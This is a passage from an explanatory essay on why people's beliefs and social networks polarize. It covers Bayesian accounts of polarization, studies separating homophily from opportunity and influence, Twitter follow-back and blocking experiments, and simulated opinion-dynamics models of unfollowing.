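| Belief in the claim after the report | 32% | 84% |

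Both follow Bayes' rule exactly and move towards the report's conclusion, but the gap between their beliefs grows from 30 percentage points to 52. They could even move in opposite directions. If the reader thinks landlords mostly pay for such reports when honest research is going against them, she might put the chance of seeing this one at 60% if the claim is true and 90% if it is false. Her belief would then fall from 30% to 22%.

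Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, apply this reasoning to the death-penalty experiment. They show that two people who agree on what the evidence would mean can't rationally change their beliefs in opposite directions if the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, but can if it also depends on a third factor. In one of their models, this factor is what most experts believe. Studies in that model get the right answer 90% of the time when the experts are right, but only 50% of the time when they are wrong, because the experts' bias then works against the truth.

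In this model, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime and also 80% sure that most experts disagree with her. She then reads one study on each side. If the experts are right, the chance of two studies disagreeing in a given order is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. If they are wrong, it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Conflicting studies are therefore evidence that the experts are wrong. Since Alice thinks the experts probably disagree with her, the conflict is also evidence that she is right, and her confidence rises from 80% to about 88%. Bob, who is 80% sure of the opposite and also thinks most experts disagree with him, becomes more confident too.

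Jern and colleagues don't claim that the students reasoned like this. The experiment can't rule it out, because nobody asked the students what they thought experts believed. Polarization by itself would therefore not have proved the students irrational, but this doesn't show that they were rational.

Coppock gives a similar example for the ratings. His climate sceptics think that few studies are any good and that a good one would almost certainly find climate change to be a hoax. By Bayes' rule, they should give a study that finds climate change real about a 0.05% chance of being good, and one that finds it a hoax about a 51% chance. Coppock doesn't think this makes them reasonable. Bayes' rule puts no limits on what people believe to begin with, so someone can follow the rule perfectly and still take film of a rocket launch as further proof that NASA faked the moon landings.

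That seems right, and it raises the question of where the trust came from. The reader may doubt the institute because it has been wrong before or because everyone she follows calls it corrupt, and the calculation is the same in both cases.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks most defences of this kind leave out a harder problem. A standard Bayesian can't predict which way her own opinion will move, because if she expected tomorrow's evidence to make her more confident, she should be more confident today. But people often can predict it. Someone who joins a group of left-wing activists can guess that she will be further left in a year. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that such predictable shifts can still be rational, because it is often unclear how a person should respond to evidence.

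A reader who finds a flaw in a study knows to discount it. If she finds none, she should trust the study only a little more, because she may have missed one. Each search can be expected to make her beliefs more accurate, but if she mainly searches studies that support the other side, her opinion will predictably move away from that side. Dorst told MIT News that people move in opposite directions because they "selectively look for flaws in different places".

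One reply to Dorst is that the reader can see what she is doing. If she knows that she looks for flaws only in studies she dislikes, she also knows that her tally is lopsided. She could examine the studies she likes just as hard, or imagine the opposite result, as Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) had people do in *Considering the opposite*. Dorst could answer that nobody has time to check everything and that a surprising result is a sensible place to start. This is a good defence of someone with limited time who hasn't noticed the pattern, but a weaker defence of someone who has noticed it and carries on.

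### More reports from a distrusted source

A correction may fail for the same reason. Suppose the institute carries out nine more studies of rent control and all of them reach the same conclusion. The reader's belief rises from 32.0% to 32.3%, and further reports will not raise it noticeably. She already thought the institute was probably slanted, and a slanted institute would publish ten such reports just as readily if the claim were false. A single report from a source she was 80% sure was honest would raise her belief from 30% to 60%. A platform that filled her feed with the institute's work would barely change her belief, and she is right to ignore that work if the institute really is slanted.

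Most people are probably less distrustful than this reader. One of the two videos in favour of a higher minimum wage featured Robert Reich, a former labour secretary known for his left-wing views, yet the videos still moved people who had initially opposed an increase towards supporting it.

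## A university's email network and the origins of homophily

If the reader distrusts the institute because everyone she follows calls it corrupt, it matters how she came to follow those people. Most people's contacts resemble them, but that alone does not show that they preferred similar people.

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton introduced the term "homophily" in a 1954 essay about friendship in two American housing projects. One project, which they called Hilltown, housed about 800 families in Pittsburgh, roughly half Black and half white. In *Living In/difference, or How to Imagine Ambi-valent Networks*, Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan (2021) went back to the study's archive. Interviewers had asked residents who their three closest friends were and whether Black and white people should live in the same projects. White residents who supported mixed housing and thought it was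 working named like-minded friends 43% more often than expected, and friends who disagreed on both points 53% less often. Lazarsfeld and Merton left out the Black residents' answers, on the grounds that too few of them opposed mixed housing.

They suggested that people enjoy hearing others endorse their opinions and so make friends with those who do. But the interviewers had spoken to each household only once, so nobody knew whether the friends had agreed before they met. Almost all the friendships were also between people of the same race, which the layout of the housing could also explain. The project housed Black and white families in separate buildings or, in one case, on separate floors, so a white resident with no racial preference would still have met mostly white neighbours.

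In a footnote, Lazarsfeld and Merton called homophily a "descriptive, not interpretative" concept, meaning a correlation between friends' characteristics, whatever its cause. Albrecht and colleagues complain that network scientists, including McPherson and colleagues, have since turned it into a natural law that excuses segregation. That seems a little unfair to McPherson and colleagues, whose review puts much more weight on geography, schools and workplaces than on people's tastes.

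### Four ways to end up with similar friends

Suppose the reader who favours rent control has a friend who favours it too. She may have met ten people at a party and kept in touch with him because he agreed with her. This is choice homophily, similarity that comes from preference. Or she may work for a housing charity where nearly everyone supports rent control, and have befriended the man at the next desk without caring what he thought. This is induced homophily, similarity that comes from who people have the opportunity to meet. Opportunity can greatly limit who becomes friends. In one study that McPherson and colleagues describe, 88% of third-graders' friendships were with children in their own grade at their own school.

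A mutual friend might also have introduced them, an example of triadic closure, the tendency of two people with a shared contact to become connected themselves. The mutual friend may have no interest in politics, but if most of her friends support rent control, so will most of the people she introduces to each other. Or he may have opposed rent control when he met the reader and changed his mind after months of hearing about the reader's landlord, in which case the friendship produced the similarity.

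A survey on a single day would show two friends who agree in every case. It might even show agreement that doesn't exist, because people tend to assume that their friends think as they do and to avoid subjects on which they might not. Following people over time helps to separate the cases. Researchers who did this with teenagers in the 1970s found that friends resembled each other in marijuana use and school achievement mostly because similar teenagers had become friends, and less because friends had changed each other. The researchers still couldn't tell whether the teenagers had preferred similar friends or had simply sat in the same classrooms.

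### Thirty thousand people and seven million emails

Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, tried to separate preference from opportunity using an academic year of email logs from a large American university. The logs covered 30,396 students, staff and affiliates and 7.2 million messages. They recorded each message's sender, recipient and time, but not its content. The researchers gave every pair of people a similarity score from 0 to 6, with one point each for matching on gender, age, status (such as undergraduate or faculty), field, year and whether they came from the United States.

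The researchers counted two people as connected on a given day if each had sent the other at least one personal email in the past 60 days. A tie was new if it existed on one day but not on the day before. With a much shorter window, old friends who hadn't emailed for a month would have been counted as a new tie when they started again. The researchers used the first 60 days to establish who already knew whom, then looked for new ties over the remaining 210. On an average day, about one unconnected pair in 200,000 formed a tie.

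To separate preference from proximity, Kossinets and Watts compared pairs who were equally close to begin with. If people prefer similar contacts, similar pairs should still be more likely to connect, even among those who already share a contact or belong to the same group. The university had no complete list of clubs and offices, so the researchers inferred groups from bulk emails. Two people counted as sharing a group if they received at least 140 of the same bulk emails in a semester.

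| Pairs compared | Odds of a new tie, multiplied for each point of similarity by | Pair scoring 6 compared with pair scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.89 | 46 times |
| Five or more steps apart in the network | 2.02 | 68 times |
| Three steps apart | 1.34 | 6 times |
| Two steps apart (a shared contact) | 1.26 | 4 times |
| In the same group | 1.03 | 1.2 times |

Across the whole university, two people who matched on everything were about 46 times as likely to connect as two who matched on nothing. Among pairs in the same group, similarity made almost no difference. Similarity varied more among pairs who shared a group than among pairs who didn't, so the groups weren't too uniform for a preference to show. Most of what looked like a preference for similar people came from similar people already being close together. About 60% of new ties joined people with a shared contact and about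 30% joined people with a shared group, with some overlap.

People may have joined those groups to meet others like themselves, which would make preference the cause. Kossinets and Watts therefore looked at who came to share a group in the spring semester. Each point of similarity multiplied the odds of sharing a group by 2.60 among pairs who had not shared one in the autumn, and by 1.26 among pairs who had. Similarity clearly affected which groups people joined, so preference may have influenced those choices. But a chemist who signs up for chemistry classes will end up among chemists even if she only wants to learn chemistry. Kossinets and Watts conclude that both choice and opportunity matter and that each reinforces the other.

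Email contacts can't change a person's age and are unlikely to change her field within a year, so influence doesn't explain these results. But political opinions do change, and Kossinets and Watts had no data on politics, race or income. A lot of university email is also about work, and people write to a lab partner whether or not they would have chosen him. Preference therefore probably matters more in whom they befriend, or follow online, than these figures suggest.

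### How a preference compounds

Kossinets and Watts speculate that even a weak preference for similar people grows over successive rounds of tie formation. In their account, each tie between similar people creates new friends of friends who are likely to be similar too, and friends of friends are the people most likely to connect next. They suggest testing this idea with simulations. *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2018) models this process. People in the model consider one potential contact at a time, drawn either from their contacts' contacts or at random from the whole network. They accept candidates from their own group more readily, and each new contact replaces an old one.

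Suppose half of the people in a network support rent control and half oppose it, and everyone accepts 70% of candidates from their own side and 30% from the other. If people met at random, 70% of their ties would be same-side. Now suppose they find 60% of candidates through existing contacts and the rest at random. A contact's contact is on a person's own side if both ties are same-side or both cross sides, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The share of candidates from a person's own side is then 0.6 × 0.58 + 0.4 × 0.5, or about 55%. With the same preference, the same-side share of new ties is (0.7 × 0.55) / (0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45), or 74%. Once these ties have replaced the old ones, the next round produces 75%, and the share levels off at about 77%.

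An observer who attributed every same-side tie to preference would think people were 3.3 times as likely to accept someone from their own side as from the other, but their preference hasn't changed and the true figure is still 2.3. If the preference were weaker, such as accepting 60% of people from their own side and 40% from the other, compounding would add less than two percentage points to the same-side share. But Asikainen and colleagues show that if people found every new contact through an existing one, even a moderate preference would eventually split the network into two groups with no ties between them. A weak preference therefore doesn't always lead to strong segregation, and much depends on how often people meet strangers.

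Asikainen and colleagues also fitted their model to real networks. For links between political blogs, they estimate that compounding could account for up to about 60% of the apparent preference for one's own party. This upper limit assumes that every link formed through triadic closure and that the network had already stabilized.

Triadic closure doesn't segregate people by itself, though. In the example, 70% of a person's contacts were on her own side at the start, but only 58% of her contacts' contacts were. If she accepted everyone her friends introduced, her circle would become more mixed. Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*, prove this more generally for a standard model of large networks with homophily. They explain that similar people tend to be connected already, so the friends of friends who are still strangers are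 more often different. They also show that connecting two people at random would mix the network more. This fits the example, where a random candidate is on the same side only 50% of the time.

The two models differ mainly over whether people still prefer those similar to themselves when a friend introduces them. Asikainen and colleagues assume they do, while Abebe and colleagues assume all introductions are equally likely to succeed. The email data fall somewhere between, because similarity still mattered among pairs with a shared contact, but much less than among people further apart in the network.

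### When friends change each other

The models treat a person's side as fixed. Once opinions can spread, the causes become much harder to separate. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with an old question from parents: "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Joey's friend Ian might jump because Joey inspired him. They might also both jump because they are thrill-seekers who became friends through a love of roller coasters, or because the bridge is collapsing. Holding Joey back would protect Ian only in the first case.

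Shalizi and Thomas prove that if some unrecorded characteristic affects both whom people befriend and what they do, observational data cannot in general show whether, or how much, friends influence one another. Suppose half the tenants in a city have insecure leases and half have secure ones, and tenants befriend only those with the same kind of lease. In any month, a tenant with an insecure lease has a 50% chance of posting in favour of rent control and a tenant with a secure lease has a 10% chance, whatever their friends do. Someone whose friend posted in March will then have a 43% chance of posting in April, while someone whose friend didn't will have a 24% chance. An analyst who didn't know about the leases would probably conclude that support for rent control was spreading between friends.

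Knowing who posted first doesn't solve this, and matching people on the characteristics in the data doesn't either. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study that matched users of an instant messaging service on 46 characteristics, but a trait not among them could still have accounted for some of the apparent influence. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) argues that researchers would need extremely rich and expensive data on why people form ties, which existing social network data are very unlikely to include.

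In a 2007 study of obesity, the social scientists Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler tried to separate influence from shared background by looking at one-sided friendships. If Pat names Lee as a friend but Lee doesn't name Pat, Lee should influence Pat more than Pat influences Lee, whereas a shared background should affect both equally. Shalizi and Thomas tested this reasoning on simulated networks of 400 people who had no influence on one another but tended to name friends with middling traits. In about 77% of the simulations, the named friend still appeared to influence the namer more than the reverse, when an unbiased test would have given 50%.

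Researchers can avoid the problem by using chance to decide who meets whom. To test for preference, they might create accounts that differ only in their politics and have them approach randomly chosen strangers, as later experiments on Twitter did. The strangers have never met these accounts, so past influence can't explain whom they accept, and any unrecorded traits will be about equally common among those approached by each side. Such an experiment can establish that a preference exists and how strong it is towards strangers, but it can't show how much of the network's existing homophily came from that preference.

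Recent measurements of opinion homophily are still observational. Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, studied replies about politics on Reddit, replies about Covid on Twitter, and Twitter follows among people discussing subjects such as abortion and gun control. They estimated users' opinions from their posts and measured the range of opinion among the people each user replied to or followed. They then compared these ranges with those in networks where they had shuffled the connections at random, keeping each user's number of connections the same. The real ranges were narrower in all three networks, with a *d* of about 0.6 for both sets of replies. The average distance between users' opinions and those of the people they replied to was also smaller than in the shuffled networks, but the difference was slighter (*d* of about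 0.2).

The pattern was stronger for follows than for replies, perhaps because people follow those they like but also reply to those who annoy them. But the follow data also covered the most polarized subjects, which may explain the difference instead. Shuffling gives everyone the same chance of meeting everyone else, so the excess similarity that Luan and colleagues found could come from preference, opportunity, triadic closure, influence or any combination of these.

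### What a platform can redesign

A platform can't decide whom its users like, but it has a lot of control over whom they come across. For instance, suggesting contacts of contacts speeds up triadic closure. The survey by Alatawi and colleagues is therefore only partly right to list homophily among the internal biases that are hard to correct.

Suppose the platform supplies all the candidates in the rent control network. If it suggested people at random instead of drawing on existing contacts, the same-side share of ties would fall from 77% to 70%. To lower the share to 50%, the platform would have to take 70% of its suggestions from the other side. Out of every 100 suggestions, users would then accept 21 people from each side, or 42 in total, compared with 53 when the platform drew on existing contacts. The platform can therefore offset users' preference for their own side, which it can't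 change, but users would turn down more of its suggestions.

Reducing segregation may take less effort if the intervention comes early. Abebe and colleagues find that in a model of a growing network, small changes to newcomers' first connections can greatly reduce long-run segregation, because later ties build on them. Asikainen and colleagues also recommend acting early, because in their model a network that relies heavily on triadic closure can stay segregated even after people's preference for similar others weakens.

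The email study points to shared activities as another possibility, since similarity hardly mattered once two people belonged to the same group. McPherson and colleagues report that hobby groups bring together a wider range of people than any other kind of voluntary association. A platform could introduce the reader to a landlord through a gardening forum, where they might exchange advice for months before either learned what the other thought about rents. Whether they stayed in touch after that would depend on their preferences.

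## Follow-back and blocking experiments on Twitter

Researchers have used Twitter, now called X, to measure how much weight people give to politics when they choose their contacts. An account there can follow almost anyone without permission, and the person it follows gets a notification and can follow back, ignore the account or block it. Researchers can therefore use accounts they control to introduce people to strangers at random and see whom they accept.

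In *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) created eight Twitter accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary Americans. The profiles differed only in which party they supported and how strongly, and each account retweeted posts from its own side. The researchers then found users who had retweeted Fox News, which leans right, or MSNBC, which leans left, and estimated each user's party from the news sites the user linked to. They randomly assigned which account followed each user. They planned to follow 6,000 people over two weeks, but after two days Twitter stopped the accounts from following anyone new, and the experiment ended with 842 users.

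Users followed back about 15% of the accounts that shared their party and about 5% of those that supported the other, according to the science news site Technology Networks. The exact difference was 9.3 percentage points, and users were nearly three times as likely to follow back someone from their own party as someone from the opposing one. If equal numbers of strangers from each party followed a user and she followed them back at these rates, about three quarters of her new ties would be with her own party. This preference is slightly stronger than the 70-to-30 preference in the rent control network.

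Offline ties, shared interests and Twitter's suggestions can't explain this result. The accounts had no offline history with anyone. Their profiles gave the same personal details whichever party they supported, so apart from politics, a Democratic user had as much in common with a Republican account as with a Democratic one. The researchers also chose whom each account followed, so users didn't come across the accounts through a recommendation algorithm.

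The 9.3-point effect of learning a stranger's politics includes people's reactions to anything else they infer from it. A Democrat who sees a Republican profile, for example, may guess at the owner's religion or manners and object to those.

Democrats and Republicans favoured their own side about equally, although some observational studies had found conservatives more homophilous. The evidence for this similarity was weak because, with only 842 users, the margin of error allowed for a difference of up to about ten points between the parties. A later experiment with 3,013 users didn't find a significant difference either.

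### Congenial content or congenial company

A user might follow a co-partisan because she wants agreeable posts in her feed, which would be a form of selective exposure, or because she wants the company of people on her own side. The accounts in the 2021 experiment offered both, so the experiment couldn't separate the two motives.

Mosleh, Martel and Rand (2024), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Partisan Bias in Tie Formation on Social Media*, separated the appeal of partisan news from that of social connection by using accounts that openly described themselves as bots, which can supply a party's news but offer little social connection. They ran three of these bots and three accounts that looked human, with one Democrat, one Republican and one political neutral in each group. Every day, each account retweeted a mainstream outlet that suited its politics. In a pretest, people expected the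 bots' posts to be about as informative as those of the human-looking accounts. Over two weeks in January and February 2023, the accounts followed 3,013 users, again people who had retweeted Fox News or MSNBC.

Users followed back human-looking accounts 17.9 percentage points more often when the accounts were co-partisan than when they were counter-partisan. For bots, the difference was 4.7 points. If users preferred co-partisan bots only because they wanted congenial content, that wish explains about a quarter of their preference for human-looking co-partisans, and social motives explain the rest.

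The split is rough, though. Users followed back bots less often overall, which leaves less room for a gap between the parties. When Mosleh and colleagues compared odds instead of percentage points, the preference was still stronger for human-looking accounts, but the difference was only just statistically significant. Their social motive also includes wanting to get political news from a fellow partisan, and a Democrat may well trust another Democrat's choice of articles more than a machine's. Part of the 13-point difference could therefore reflect a preference for content chosen by a fellow partisan.

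*Rooting for the same team* (Ajzenman, Ferman and Sant'Anna, 2025) made a similar comparison in Brazil. Users who supported the same presidential candidate and the same football club as an account were ten percentage points more likely to follow it back if it looked like a person than if it was openly an automated source of information. Users who supported a rival club followed both kinds of account back at similar rates, so looking human helped an account mainly with people who had a lot in common with it.

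Headline experiments can't detect this motive, because participants choose articles rather than people to associate with. The reader who favours rent control may choose whom to follow for reasons that have little to do with what she wants to read, but her choice will still determine which articles reach her.

### Attraction and aversion

Mosleh and colleagues used the neutral accounts to measure liking for one's own side separately from dislike of the other. Compared with the neutral human-looking account, the follow-back rate was 8.1 percentage points higher for co-partisans and 9.9 points lower for counter-partisans. The two effects were about equal in size, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. They point out that reducing hostility between the parties would therefore leave much of the homophily in place.

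This depends on users seeing the neutral account as neutral. It retweeted Reuters, the Associated Press, the BBC and the American public broadcaster NPR. In *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024) measured the slant of posts from a neutral account that used the same four sources. The posts were much closer in slant to those of their Democratic accounts than to those of their Republican ones. Some Republicans may have seen such an account as mildly Democratic. But the attraction and aversion that Mosleh and colleagues measured didn't differ significantly between the parties, so this probably didn't distort the overall result much.

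Aversion was clearly stronger in a follow-up survey of 990 people who said they had Twitter accounts. They imagined that a man called Thomas Maddocks had just followed them. His profile described him as a proud father and either a lifelong Democrat who backed Biden, a lifelong Republican who backed Trump, or a lifelong sports fan. He fared 20.5 points worse as a counter-partisan than as a sports fan, but only 6.2 points better as a co-partisan, and that smaller gain might be due to chance.

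The survey included many people who weren't politically active. Among respondents who said they had retweeted Fox News or MSNBC, as the users in the field experiment had, attraction rose to 13.8 points and aversion was 20.1, a difference that was no longer significant. Perhaps politically active people seek out their own side, while others mostly just avoid the opposition. However, the survey choices were hypothetical, and Noh's headline experiment suggests that people are more partisan when a choice doesn't commit them to anything.

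Participants also explained their choices in writing, and the researchers used the language model GPT-4 to sort the explanations. Of those who ignored the counter-partisan, 75% mentioned not wanting to see his posts, and 58% mentioned his party. Of the minority who followed him back, 66% mentioned curiosity. Content appears more important in the answers about ignoring him than in the results of the field experiment. People may not know how much they care about whom they associate with, or may think that avoiding someone's posts sounds more reasonable than avoiding the person.

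### Blocking

A user who ignores a new follower may still see the follower's posts when a shared contact retweets them. Blocking the follower keeps all of those posts out of the user's timeline and prevents the follower from contacting the user. Blocking is therefore a better test of challenge avoidance than the likes and clicks in earlier studies.

In December 2020, Martel and colleagues used ten human-looking accounts to follow 2,010 people who had posted under Trump or Biden campaign hashtags. Users were about 12 times as likely to block a counter-partisan as a co-partisan. The difference was 5.7 percentage points, which implies that about 6% of users blocked counter-partisans and 0.5% blocked co-partisans. In a second experiment, in spring 2022, users were 4.3 times as likely to block a counter-partisan as a neutral account, but they blocked co-partisans and neutral accounts at about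 the same rate. Blocking therefore seems to reflect only aversion to counter-partisans, unlike following back.

Martel and colleagues argue that blocking may matter as much as following back, or more. They note that users in the second experiment were only 1.47 times as likely to follow back a co-partisan as a neutral account. But ratios look large when an event is rare, and more than nine in ten users did not block the counter-partisan. Opposing politics raised blocking by 6.8 percentage points, which is similar to the 5.5-point increase in follow-backs from shared politics. A block does last longer, since a user who ignores a stranger can still come across that person later.

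In the first experiment, Democrats were 26 times as likely to block a Republican as a fellow Democrat, while Republicans were about three times as likely to block a Democrat as a fellow Republican. The accounts' posts probably explain much of this difference. The Republican accounts retweeted outlets rated less reliable, and their posts were more slanted and slightly more toxic. When 606 survey participants saw similar profiles without any posts, they still blocked counter-partisans about three times as often as neutral accounts, but the two parties no longer differed significantly. The field experiments therefore measured people's combined reaction to an account's party label and its posts.

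Across two surveys, 96 people chose to block the account and gave their main reason. The most common reason, given by 27%, was that they never wanted to see what it posted, while 5% didn't want it to see their own posts. Martel and colleagues conclude that people block mainly to control what appears in their feeds, not out of hostility or fear of harassment. That seems too strong, because nearly three quarters of the blockers gave some other reason. The profiles also showed no posts, so anyone who objected to the content had to guess what it would be, probably from the account's party.

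The blocking is consistent with Garrett's work. He found that people did little to avoid opposing views in stories that mixed viewpoints, but he expected them to avoid one-sided sources. An account with a campaign slogan in its profile looks more like a one-sided source.

### What a shared football club can do

Ajzenman and colleagues tested whether having a football club in common makes people more willing to connect across political lines. They ran the experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, between Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Brazilian football clubs inspire fierce loyalty, and their supporters don't divide neatly by politics. The researchers created Twitter accounts that displayed a candidate, a club or both, and used them to follow 4,620 politically active users in 43 rounds between July and December. After five days, they counted how many users had followed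 back or blocked the accounts.

| Follow-backs (blocks) per 100 users | Opposing candidate | No candidate shown | Same candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival club | 16.0 (14.6) | 22.9 (2.3) | 32.4 (1.1) |
| No club shown | 16.8 (13.0) | not tested | 36.8 (0.7) |
| Same club | 20.3 (8.5) | 36.3 (0.9) | 40.8 (0.6) |

Among accounts that showed no politics, supporting the same club as the user raised the follow-back rate by about 13 percentage points. These accounts were followed back nearly as often as accounts that backed the user's candidate. When an account backed the opposing candidate, sharing a club raised the follow-back rate by only about four points but reduced the blocking rate by more, from 14.6% to 8.5%.

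For the reader and the landlord, this suggests that a shared interest in gardening would help most while neither knows the other's views on rents. It may also make them less likely to block each other once they learn those views. But the users in Brazil saw a stranger's club and candidate at the same time, and months of useful advice about tomatoes might create a stronger attachment than a line in a profile.

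The preference also weakened after the election, when supporting the same candidate raised follow-backs by 16.8 points, compared with 21.2 before and during the campaign. The football World Cup began three weeks after the vote, and Ajzenman and colleagues thought that cheering for the same national team might bring the two sides closer. They found no significant further decline in the preference, even while Brazil was winning. Still, the earlier fall of about a fifth within months suggests that how much people care about a stranger's politics depends partly on how much politics is going on around them.

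### A friend in common

The university email study found that most new ties joined people with a shared contact, but it could not measure how much the contact itself had contributed, because two people with a shared contact may also have the same interests or keep meeting at the same parties. In *Tendencies toward triadic closure*, Mosleh, Eckles and Rand (2025) used another Twitter experiment to isolate the contact's effect.

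The researchers describe the procedure in *The invisible handshake* (2025), a summary for general readers. Suppose an account run by the researchers follows Ben, an ordinary user, and he follows it back. Carla follows Ben but has no link to the account. The account then follows Carla, and if she looks at its profile, she sees that Ben follows it. For a randomly chosen group of people in Carla's position, the researchers briefly blocked and unblocked Ben before the account followed them. This broke its link with Ben, so no shared contact appeared. The introduction was otherwise the same.

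The shared contact made people 35% more likely to follow back, and the effect was larger when they had interacted more with that contact. Mosleh and colleagues call this tendency substantial but much smaller than observational studies suggest. Much of the triadic closure in real networks must therefore come from other things friends of friends share, including more chances to meet.

A 35% increase is also much smaller than the near-tripling from a shared party in 2021, though the two experiments used different accounts and users. If a mutual contact also raised the follow-back rate for counter-partisans by 35%, that rate would go from about 5% to 7%, still less than half the rate for co-partisans with no mutual contact. The experiment didn't test this, and a friend's implied endorsement might matter more when the stranger supports the other party.

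### From strangers to whole networks

Every experiment that compared users' responses to their own side and the other side found that they preferred their own, but the size of the preference varied a lot. The difference in follow-backs was 4.8 points in the December 2020 experiment and 20 in Brazil. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, a Twitter study of how people respond to corrections, also found the preference and checked that users had noticed its accounts' politics. Researchers don't appear to have repeated the follow-back experiments on any other platform, and the American tests described here ended in February 2023, before Twitter became X. A stranger's politics might matter less, or might never come up, on a site where people mostly connect with those they already know.

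The users were also unusual, because the researchers chose Americans who had shared partisan news or campaign hashtags and who presumably care more about politics than most. The human-looking accounts in the American partisan experiments of 2022 and 2023 all appeared to belong to white men, and race also affects who gets followed back. *Racial Minorities Face Discrimination From Across the Political Spectrum* reports an experiment in which 5,951 Twitter users followed back Black accounts less often than white ones, whatever the users' own politics.

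The most important limit of experiments with random strangers is that they can't show how much of a whole network's sorting comes from users' preference for their own party. Quintana-Mathé, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied existing follower ties instead and found that geographic proximity was the dominant predictor of who follows whom. Similarity in age and in race or ethnicity was also quite important, while partisanship played a relatively minor role. Following people nearby also led users to follow people of their own party, an example of induced homophily.

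These results are compatible with the experiments. A Democrat in a mostly Democratic city may follow hundreds of neighbours, colleagues and local businesses without thinking about politics, and still not follow back the one Republican stranger who follows her. She does prefer fellow Democrats, but that preference had few chances to affect whom she follows.

Mosleh and colleagues (2021) infer that reducing political sorting may require algorithms to "actively counteract" people's psychological biases. Their experiments support part of this by showing that partisans would sort themselves to some extent even if a platform introduced everyone at random, so removing an algorithm's bias would not by itself produce evenly mixed networks. The experiments don't show how much an algorithm adds to sorting in practice, for instance by showing people new accounts that they then follow, because the researchers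 made all the introductions themselves.

As in the rent control network, counteracting users' preference for their own party would lead them to turn down more of a platform's suggestions. If users accepted 15% of co-partisans and 5% of counter-partisans, the platform would have to draw three quarters of its suggestions from the other party to produce evenly mixed ties. Users would then accept seven or eight out of every 100 suggestions, compared with 15 if every suggestion came from their own party. *Breaking the Bubble* (Blattner and Rasocha, 2025) found in a Brazilian field experiment that the most hostile partisans avoided conversations with the other side, so the people such a policy is meant to reach may also be the most likely to refuse.

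If geography causes most of the sorting, an easier option for a platform may be to suggest fewer accounts from the user's own area and more from places with different politics, chosen for a shared interest such as gardening. Some of those people would be counter-partisans, and the Brazilian results suggest that users would accept more of them if their profiles didn't mention politics.

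## Simulated networks in which users unfollow or leave

The Twitter experiments recorded how people respond to a single stranger, but a whole network forms over years of such responses. Since nobody can rerun those years with more tolerant users or a different platform, researchers use simulations to test such changes. In a simulation, made-up users repeatedly apply a few simple rules while the researchers observe how their network changes.

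If simulated users who unfollow people they disagree with always end up in separate camps, then unfollowing is enough to divide a network that works like the simulated one. That doesn't establish that unfollowing divided Twitter, because many other mechanisms may produce the same camps. In *The roots of polarization in the individual reward system*, simulated agents polarize through confirmation bias alone, and like-minded contacts or personalized content make them polarize faster and more strongly. Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, simulate a recommender that learns from its users' reactions. A user's chance of reacting well to an item depends on how closely it matches her tastes and on the strength of her confirmation bias. If the match is 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, the chance is 75% at a bias of 1 and 90% at a bias of 2. They prove that in this model the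 recommendations become less varied over time, even if the recommender has no data about the user's friends.

Any of several mechanisms can produce echo chambers on its own, so a simulation that ends in them is only weak evidence that its mechanism is the one that causes them in real networks. Such a simulation is more useful for finding out which assumptions the result depends on.

### Unfollowing people who disagree

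Opinion-dynamics models represent each person's opinion as a number and specify how contact with others changes it. Many assume bounded confidence, in which only opinions fairly close to a person's own can influence her. *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (Sasahara, Chen and colleagues, 2019) combines bounded confidence with unfollowing. In its basic setup, 100 users follow an average of four others each, and their opinions start at random points between −1 and 1. Each user sees the ten most recent posts and reposts from the accounts she follows, and each post has its own opinion value.

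At every step the program picks one user at random. She first adjusts her opinion. She ignores any post that lies further from her own view than a fixed tolerance, and moves part of the way towards the average of the rest:

new opinion = *o* + *μ* × (*m* − *o*)

Here *o* is her current opinion, *m* is the average of the posts within her tolerance, and *μ* is the strength of influence. At *μ* = 0 she never changes her mind, and at *μ* = 1 she adopts the average.

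Suppose the reader who favours rent control stands at 0.3, where 1 is complete support, with a tolerance of 0.4 and an influence strength of 0.5. She sees posts at 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8. Six of them lie within 0.4 of her opinion, and their average is 0.5, so she moves to 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 0.4. If all ten posts had influenced her, their average of 0.24 would have moved her slightly the other way, to 0.27. The update also shifts her range of tolerance from between −0.1 and 0.7 to between 0 and 0.8, so a mildly sceptical post at −0.05 could have influenced her before but no longer can.

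Next she either reposts something she found acceptable or writes a post expressing her own opinion. Finally, with a probability that the researchers set, she picks one of the posts outside her tolerance, unfollows whoever put it on her screen and follows someone new. In the example, three of the four posts outside her tolerance oppose rent control, and the fourth supports it too strongly for her.

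With a tolerance of 0.4, the network usually breaks into two groups with no ties between them, and the members of each group hold similar opinions. Sasahara and colleagues call this polarization, although neither group has to be extreme. A narrower tolerance produces more groups, and a wide enough one leads everybody to the same opinion.

The researchers then removed influence and unfollowing from the model one at a time. When users influenced one another but never unfollowed anyone, opinions could still divide after a long time, but the ties between users didn't change. When users unfollowed people but never changed their minds, like-minded users clustered together, though full separation could take a very long time. Users separated about ten times as fast when influence and unfollowing were both fairly strong as when either was weak.

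Influence and unfollowing speed each other up through their effect on users in the middle. A user halfway between the camps can tolerate members of both. Once influence draws her towards one camp, her friends in the other fall outside her tolerance and she starts to unfollow them. The accounts she follows instead make her feed more uniform, which draws her further towards the first camp.

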